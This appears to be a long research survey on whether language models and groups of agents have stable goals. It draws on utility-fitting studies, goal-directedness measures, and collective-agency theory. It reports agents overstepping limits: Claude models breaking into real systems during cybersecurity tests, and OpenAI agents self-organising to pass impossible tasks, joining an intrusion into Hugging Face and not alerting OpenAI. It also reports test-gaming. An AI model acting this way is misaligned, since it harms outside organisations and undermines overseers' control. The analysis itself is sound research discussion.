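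Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' choices were less favorable to later changes in their values, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist such changes. A more reassuring finding was that more capable models tended to choose against outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

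Shah's objection that some utility function fits any behaviour has little force here, because the researchers fixed the outcomes in advance and tested the fitted utilities on further choices. The utilities could have failed to match those choices, and they matched noticeably less well for small models.

A good fit doesn't show whose preferences the utility function describes. In another part of the study, a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered as various American politicians would, and the researchers computed separate utilities for each, so the same parameters yielded many utility functions depending on the character in the prompt. If language models simulate characters, the consistent ranking may belong to the helpful assistant that developers trained the model to play. It also remains to be shown that the ranking affects anything except answers to questions about preferences.

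### Changing the question

A model told to answer only "A" or "B" cannot answer "neither" without breaking the instruction. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from the 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale offered that as the middle option.

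This result weakens the claim about unequal lives more than the claim about coherence. A model that is indifferent between all 11 countries still fits a utility function, one that gives them all the same value. But GPT-4o then has two different utility functions depending on whether the form has a middle box, and anyone predicting its behaviour needs to know which to use. It might also have no utility function over these outcomes, because "no preference" could mean what Thornley calls a preferential gap rather than indifference. Offering the model eleven lives in one country or ten in another would help to distinguish the two, since an indifferent model should choose the eleven.

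Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring any nationality if asked outright, and argued that its preferences showed up only across a large number of choices. On this view, the model has preferences but was trained to give a polite, neutral answer. That is possible, but the model might equally have no preference and pick arbitrarily when forced to choose.

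Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five leading models of the time. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries' populations. In a simulated hiring task, models rated pairs of cover letters that differed only in tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Telling the models to explain themselves before rating the letters changed the ratings substantially for some pairs of tones.

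Newer models are also sensitive to wording. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offered models a choice that included a premium product and varied the circumstances of the purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent. Someone with stable preferences could reasonably spend more on a treat. The rate also rose by 36 per cent when the buyer paid with a gift card instead of a current account. This is harder to justify, since the money buys the same things, but people also make choices like this.

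Companies and researchers use models to turn a person's description of their tastes into numerical scores. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce the average scores, and found that the judgments were not self-consistent. Because the scores describe what somebody else wants, they are weak evidence about a model's own aims. But they do show that coherence on one kind of question does not guarantee coherence on another.

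### Preferences that do not affect effort

If a model's ranking of outcomes works as a goal, the model should do more to bring about the outcomes near the top. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to four groups of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, so these models' stated preferences were highly coherent too.

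Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each job as a competition and said a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each one was for.

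Over 8,400 pairs, when the panel picked a winner, it chose the work for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and models worked no better for the chance to save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake.

The models could have done better work, since their output won 76.8 per cent of comparisons when the prompt ended with a plea for effort. This makes the result hard to reconcile with the rational-agent model. An expected-utility maximiser that can improve its chance of winning should try harder when it values the prize more, unless the drawbacks of extra effort outweigh the gain. If effort has no drawbacks, it should do its best every time, and the plea should have had no effect.

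Consequences did matter in one case, when success would fund a harmful cause. The models' work then won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with their work for a competition with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and had already excluded outright refusals. The habit of refusing harmful requests had apparently spread to doing worse work on the ones the models accepted. This is at least a small sign of a value that works across different tasks, though the models' individual rankings did not produce the same aversion.

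The study does not rule out that preferences affect a model's behavior in other ways. They might affect which action it takes without affecting the quality of its prose, as Mazeika and colleagues' open questions suggest. Similarly, a civil servant may write equally good briefs for policies they like and dislike, yet vote only for those they like. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models, because of the cost. They did show that a well-fitting utility function is poor evidence of motivation.

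### How fully models use their abilities

For assigned goals, a simple success rate is not enough, because a model can fail through lack of ability or lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They compare the result a model achieves with the result it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

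$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{full-ability result} - \text{random result}}$$

One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. To find the full-ability result, the researchers separately had the model estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If random pairs gave a 15-centimetre tower on average, the simulated builder managed 18 and the model managed 16.5, the model's goal-directedness would be 0.5. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

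Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed, even though the tasks never involved more than five blocks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped, and telling them the answer did not matter hurt, but the encouragement fell far short of making them fully goal-directed.

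Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, and most also ranked similarly in how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly general trait, but here it means pursuing whatever goal the prompt contains. Everitt and colleagues say their method does not look for goals that a model brings to the task. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal well.

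The experiments date from March and April 2025. The researchers could not test reasoning models properly because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. METR's later results on long tasks suggest that newer agents persist much better, but its time-horizon measure doesn't separate effort from ability either.

A more recent experiment shows how a habit can look like a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on small mazes that it could see in full. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to the look of a particular maze. In mazes with a locked door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

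The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. It probably made these detours because keys are useful in nearly every game it had read about, although someone who saw only the detours might conclude that it had a goal of collecting keys. The experiment involved a single modest model in an artificial setting, but it shows why a recurring pattern of behaviour is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

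Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze from the network's internal activity, including the model's own position and the goal. They argue that researchers need to study internal activity as well as behaviour. The map brings the system closer to the textbook picture of an agent with beliefs, at least while it is solving a maze.

### Bias and variance in mistakes

Another way to look for a goal is to examine what happens when a model goes wrong. A system that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, whereas a system with no stable goal should make different ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement by running the same model on the same question many times and dividing its error into two parts:

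$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and three models each answer four times.

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
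|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The models in the top two rows are equally inaccurate, but only the one in the top row is consistently wrong. The model in the bottom row is more accurate than the one in the top row but more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of this calculation for probabilities over multiple-choice answers.

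The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The clearest result was that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were still considerably more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

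Model size had a mixed effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

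Averaging several answers reduces the problem, because with $E$ independent runs the variance falls to $1/E$ of its original size while the bias stays the same. If the model in the bottom row averaged four runs, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers. The method is much less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email, with the alternatives.

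Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the rational-agent model would be a poor guide to how such systems fail. But their measurements support a weaker conclusion.

Error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a system becomes more consistent. If bias² fell from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence would rise from 0.2 to 0.67, although the system would be more accurate and less erratic. Something similar happened with Qwen3 on the hardest questions, where larger models performed better but variance fell more slowly than bias.

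Erratic results are also compatible with a fixed goal. A weak chess player may want to win every game and still lose to a grandmaster in a different way each time. Everitt and colleagues adjust for ability for this reason, but the division into bias and variance includes no such adjustment.

The researchers also measured bias against a known right answer, so they would detect a hidden goal only if it changed the answers to these questions. They acknowledge that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted, and they expect the bias from such a mismatch, where there is one, to dominate as models improve. This is a large concession, because Soares is worried about that case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of returning the expected answers to programming tests was a bias of this kind.

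Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that getting an AI to behave like a system that optimises one fixed objective takes considerable effort, because such systems make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. This resembles Drexler's argument about the space of possible designs and has the same weakness, since developers choose what to build and put enormous effort into making agents finish their tasks. The best agents now complete far longer tasks than the models in the study could, which they could hardly do without correcting many of their mistakes along the way. Hägele and colleagues say that this kind of correction would reduce incoherence.

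### Single-minded pursuit of an assigned task

Some of the best evidence about newer models comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while being tested on their cybersecurity skills. The prompts described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

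Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It at first regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. The later assessment was harsher and identified both biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even if this could cause harm.

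To find out what was driving the behaviour, Anthropic returned to points in the recorded runs, changed the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. This is close in spirit to Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system acts differently when it learns that its actions have different effects. The models differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, although it acknowledged more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
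- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself after realising that its surroundings were real. When the researchers reran it, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

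Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed, which is a small-scale example of Bostrom's argument about resources, but the money was for an assignment that would have ended when the model completed it. The incidents fit the part of Soares's argument about persistence despite obstacles but don't support the part about aims that nobody assigned.

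The incidents also complicate the comparison with industrial accidents. A mistake in the set-up made them possible, but much of the models' conduct was far from random. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. However, the research model stopped in some reruns and not in others, and this was the most important difference. A model can evidently pursue a task consistently and still be unreliable at judging when to give it up.

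These findings call for caution, partly because Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it had agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The company found the incidents by searching an enormous number of records for trouble, so they do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The models also had instructions to attack something. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. A search for hidden goals cannot prove that there are none, because models do not always write down everything that influences them.

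### How far trained character carries over

If one set of values governed all of a model's behaviour, changing those values in one setting should change what the model does in others. Mazeika and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. A model they trained to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly became less politically biased on questions it had not seen in training. But the training and the test both concerned preferences between outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that such a change would affect what the model does in other tasks.

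Training on documents has generalized less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that produces the finished assistant. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. OpenAI calls these early negative results, and they concern one model.

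The content of the training seems to matter. *Teaching Claude Why*, a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in May 2026, tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model might misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is rather different from facing such a dilemma.

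If training affects a model's behaviour only in situations similar to the training, a single hidden goal is somewhat less likely, because a bad aim learned in one kind of training may also be limited to similar situations. Good behaviour in tests is then less reassuring too, since it may not extend to situations that weren't tested. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5, partly because the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

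## Whether many AI components together act as one agent

Researchers have mostly looked for goals in one model at a time, but many AI products now combine several models or run many copies of one. The combined system might have a lasting goal even if none of its parts does. This matters a great deal for Drexler, whose proposal relies on narrow services staying separate, and for anyone who expects a patchwork AGI. In his 2019 report, Drexler calls the case for treating any system of rational agents as a single agent "extraordinarily weak".

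### Why rational parts need not form a rational whole

Drexler starts by supposing that each service is a rational agent with its own utility function. If the services together formed one rational agent, the whole would need a utility function too, and there is no standard way to construct one.

Suppose two services have to agree on plan X or plan Y. The first gives X a utility of 3 and Y a utility of 1, while the second gives X 0 and Y 1. The totals are 3 for X and 2 for Y, so the pair should choose X. But a utility function has no natural unit, so we could equally multiply all the second service's numbers by ten. That makes the totals 3 for X and 11 for Y, so the pair should choose Y. The two services' preferences don't determine which total is right. By Harsanyi's theorem, a rational group of rational members must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but the theorem doesn't supply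 the weights.

Rational parts can also produce a result that suits none of them. Suppose two services share a server, and each can send requests at a normal rate or flood the server. The table gives the number of jobs each service finishes, with the first service's number first.

| | Second service sends normally | Second service floods |
|---|---|---|
| First service sends normally | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
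| First service floods | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each service finishes more jobs by flooding, whatever the other does. So both flood, and each finishes two jobs when it could have finished three. A single agent that valued both services' jobs would never choose this outcome.

Drexler's most basic objection is that treating two competing AI services as one agent hides the client's ability to use one to check the other. Someone who hires a design service, for example, can ask a competitor what is wrong with the design. Drexler regards such rivalry as useful. He adds that fixed functions can't collude, because they can't negotiate or adapt their behaviour to another system's purpose. That is true of a translation program, but language-model agents that exchange messages can do both, even though their parameters stay fixed while they work. His reassurance therefore covers a smaller share of components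 today than it did in 2019.

These arguments refute the claim that rational parts *must* add up to a single rational agent. They don't show that this never happens, and Drexler accepts that people could build an agent out of services. He also considers it a real concern that troublesome agent behaviour could emerge unintentionally.

### Three components vote on a bridge

The town that wants a footbridge has three candidate designs, A, B and C. One component of the town's design system ranks them by cost, another by strength and a third by building time.

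| Component | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Strength | B | C | A |
| Building time | C | A | B |

Suppose the system compares designs two at a time and follows the majority.

1. Between A and B, the cost and building-time components prefer A, so A wins 2 to 1.
2. Between B and C, the cost and strength components prefer B, so B wins 2 to 1.
3. Between C and A, the strength and building-time components prefer C, so C wins 2 to 1.

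Each component ranks the options consistently, but the group's preferences form a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), so no utility function can represent them.

The order of the votes now decides which bridge the town gets. If the town votes between A and B first, and then between the winner and C, it builds C. If it starts with B and C, it builds A, and if it starts with A and C, it builds B.

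Fixing the order in advance makes the outcome predictable but doesn't give the group a ranking. Suppose the system always starts with A against B, and so chooses C when all three designs are available. If A's supplier goes bankrupt, only B and C remain, and the system chooses B. Losing a design it was going to reject has changed its choice. Someone could still write down a utility function that depends on the order of the votes and the list of candidates, but that function would only restate the voting procedure.

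Engineers could easily remove the circle by converting strength and building time into money and adding everything up, or by letting one component decide. The three components would then choose as a single agent would. So whether a group has a utility function depends on how it combines its members' judgements as well as on who its members are.

### A causal test for collective agents

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a formal test. A group is a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one rational decision-maker in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group does. The test extends Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. Roughly, it works like this:

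1. Describe the group in detail, including what each part tries to achieve and how its choices affect the world.
2. Write a simpler model with a single decision-maker, and state which parts of the detailed model each of its variables stands for.
3. Change something in the detailed model, such as which outcomes earn a reward, and work out what the group does.
4. Make the matching change in the simpler model and work out what the single agent does.
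5. If the results agree for every change that has a match in the simpler model, that model is a valid summary of the group.

Jørgensen and colleagues also address Shah's objection that anything maximises some utility function. They count something as a non-trivial agent only if it would act differently in some changed circumstances.

Their main example is actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward itself.

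Suppose the actor can press a left or a right button. The left button turns on a lamp with probability 0.2 and the right button with probability 0.7. A reward follows with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. An accurate critic predicts

$$\text{left: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

$$\text{right: } 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

and the actor presses the right button. If an experimenter reverses the rule so that the reward usually comes when the lamp is off, the accurate predictions become 0.74 for left and 0.34 for right, and the actor switches to the left button. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the probabilities are, so the actor and critic together form a collective agent that maximises reward.

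Examined separately, neither the actor nor the critic seems to have an incentive to influence the lamp, but the pair does. An inspector who checked the system for unwanted incentives one part at a time would miss this. However, the one-agent model doesn't include the critic, so an engineer can't use it to predict what will happen if the critic breaks.

### A shared goal is not enough

Components with the same goal don't always count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can picture as two programs that each choose between an old and a new file format. Their shared utility is 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they choose different formats, because then they can't read each other's files.

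A single agent choosing for both programs would pick the new format. But if both programs start with the old format, switching alone would reduce the utility from 1 to 0, so both can stay with the old format indefinitely. In that case, the one-agent model predicts their behavior incorrectly. Its prediction would be correct if each program assumed that the other would adapt to its choice. Two programs with the same goal can therefore behave differently from a single agent, depending on how each expects the other to respond.

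AI components that run on the same model don't necessarily act as one agent. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated populations of 50 agents that all used one GPT model and chose which road to take. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents based on two other families of models shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. A single planner directing all 50 cars would have used both roads, so the agents were behaving alike without being coordinated.

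### How the voting rule changes the result

Jørgensen and colleagues also applied their test to a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total pollution. Each country sets its pollution level by vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and checked whether a model that treats each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. They compared the model's error with that of a forecast of no change.

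| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error compared with forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty the best policy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the middle vote | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

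The result for the first rule is unsurprising, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the form that the one-agent model assumes. The result for median voting is more informative, because it wasn't guaranteed. Pollution levels lie on a single scale and each citizen prefers levels closer to a personal favourite, which probably helps, because majority votes then can't run in a circle as they did with the three bridges.

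Under the random-dictator rule, treating a country as one agent was counterproductive, even though a single rational person made each decision. Whether the same citizens formed something close to a collective agent could therefore depend on the decision rule. This was a proof of concept with very simple preferences and no language models.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that supports Drexler. A group can't be a non-trivial collective agent if none of the parts behind its decision ever changes how it acts when circumstances change, provided the simpler model preserves everything the parts respond to. A chain of fixed translation programs therefore can't become an agent by itself. Collective agency is much harder to rule out when the components read messages and revise their plans.

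### Ten thousand agents and a proof

Two projects from 2026 show what large groups of such components do in practice. Both used OpenAI's agents, but people organised one group, and the other organised itself.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

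The agents ran on an unreleased model and worked in groups, exchanging messages only within their own group. Researchers gave the groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the new result.

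They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages in all.

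Describing this system as one agent with the goal of solving the problem is fairly accurate. The agents worked on what the researchers assigned and changed their work when the assignment changed. Some groups tried to prove a statement while others tried to disprove it, but this isn't a serious objection, because a single mathematician might also try both.

The description leaves out the people involved. Staff chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on one, replaced the model with a newer version during the project, and arranged for groups to share ideas. Someone who knew only the agents' goals could not have predicted the move to Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The project as a whole is best described as an organisation with human managers,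 similar to a research institute.

The winning group is harder to classify because OpenAI reports how many agents there were and how long they took, but not how they divided the work. Those numbers fit either ten thousand specialists following a common plan or thousands of near-copies trying similar ideas until one succeeded.

### An organisation that nobody planned

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later took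 part in an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Most of the agents that went looking for help had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they wanted a passing score anyway. Within a day they had developed distinct roles:

- A founder started the main message board to ask for help with its own task. About ten hours later it handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget.
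- The newcomer became a coordinator, reasoning: "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active.
- Other agents passed work further down. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.
- Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the others something.
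- Owners looked after shared resources, and could post words such as HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering.

A one-agent description explains some of this well. The group kept pursuing one aim by several routes, and when a new route looked promising, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. The agents also shared a belief that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI used no such scorer. Saying that the group wanted to pass and thought the scorer would check its method explains days of unnecessary work by hundreds of agents far more briefly than a separate account of each agent would.

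Other events make little sense if the group was a single agent, which would not need to recruit itself or check its own identity. One agent promised to risk its task, then tried to put this off for two hours, and gave in after another agent pressured it. A different agent withdrew from an experiment it had invented, because the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. Agents overwrote one another's work and complained about it. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that they could sign their messages.

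The agents that sacrificed their tasks are weaker evidence for a collective mind than they might seem. Recruiters chose agents with little left to lose, and many of those already believed that the scorer would fail them. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent in that position can help the group while giving up almost nothing it values. But self-interest is not the whole explanation, since some agents also appealed to fairness or to the benefit for hundreds of others.

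The agents are again best described as an organisation, this time one without human managers. This description accounts for both their common aim and the need for persuasion, assignments and rules. It also fits how the activity ended. On 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators of the intrusion, stopped running at the same moment. Work on the intrusion fell sharply, partly for this reason and partly because of the lack of useful results.

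The group's rules came from its members. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed, and when one proposed emailing a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. The investigators found that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

The incident is not a fair test of Drexler's design, because it involved general agents with similar aims, whereas his design uses narrow services with separate tasks. It does support his concern about unintended agent behaviour, though the behaviour was more dramatic than he expected. He had predicted that harmful interactions between services would be routine and that researchers would learn to handle them through experience.

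### What "swarm" means

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport objected to the excitement about the incident, starting with the word "swarm". He described an AI agent as just an ordinary program that calls a language model in a loop. The prompt grows with every step, and a long prompt can confuse the model, so the program may run one step in a second loop with a fresh prompt and keep only the result. Newport thought "prompt management strategy" was a better name for this than "swarm".

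In that arrangement, the extra loops are parts of one job, so the system is closer to one agent than to many. But on 1 September, Newport added a correction, noting that the investigators' report implied that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops and that these had begun to communicate without a common program controlling them. People use "swarm" for both arrangements, so the term is a poor guide to whether a system is one agent or many.

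Newport also noted that the model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate, which makes the communication less mysterious. He warned against treating a model's written reasoning as a record of its motives, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. This is a good reason to be careful with the remark about sacrifice, but it is less of a problem for the evidence about organisation, because researchers can count who sent assignments to whom, and who then did the work, without trusting anyone's stated reasons.

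Those counts have a different weakness, because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous set of records. Axios reports that these tools sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

A reader who replied to Newport defended talk of goals on practical grounds. The reader argued that the agents would have behaved differently if they had not believed that a scorer would examine their methods. Someone could test that prediction without taking a view on whether the agents are conscious, and Jørgensen and colleagues' test addresses this kind of question.

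### Teams with a common task

Both of OpenAI's groups were very large, and neither was part of a controlled experiment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine using the same model on the same task. The team's manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that kills if doctors miss it. They had two goals: to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and to keep the average cost at or below \$1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one cost \$500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be

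$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars. The goals were therefore incompatible, and the agents had to decide how to trade lives against money.

Teams generally built less safe programs. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a test of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, would have poorly predicted how a given team would behave.

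Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They used a language model to check the records for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the five models, single agents scored on average 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours, which statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

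The remedies support the same explanation. Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety document for the whole team. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents.

Nine copies of a model with a common task were therefore not equivalent to one copy. Describing the team as an organisation in which nobody was responsible for safety leads directly to the remedy that worked, because the trouble was often that none of the copies had looked at the whole system. Describing the team as one agent whose utility function gave less weight to patients' lives might fit the finished programs, but it would suggest the wrong repair. The experiments used only Claude models, so it is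 unclear how far the result extends.

### Teams that serve different people

In many real settings, agents that share a resource work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this with five models and 77 scenarios. Each scenario compared a team in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served every user.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. The best plan was to run the most valuable jobs and drop the rest. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the greatest possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not.

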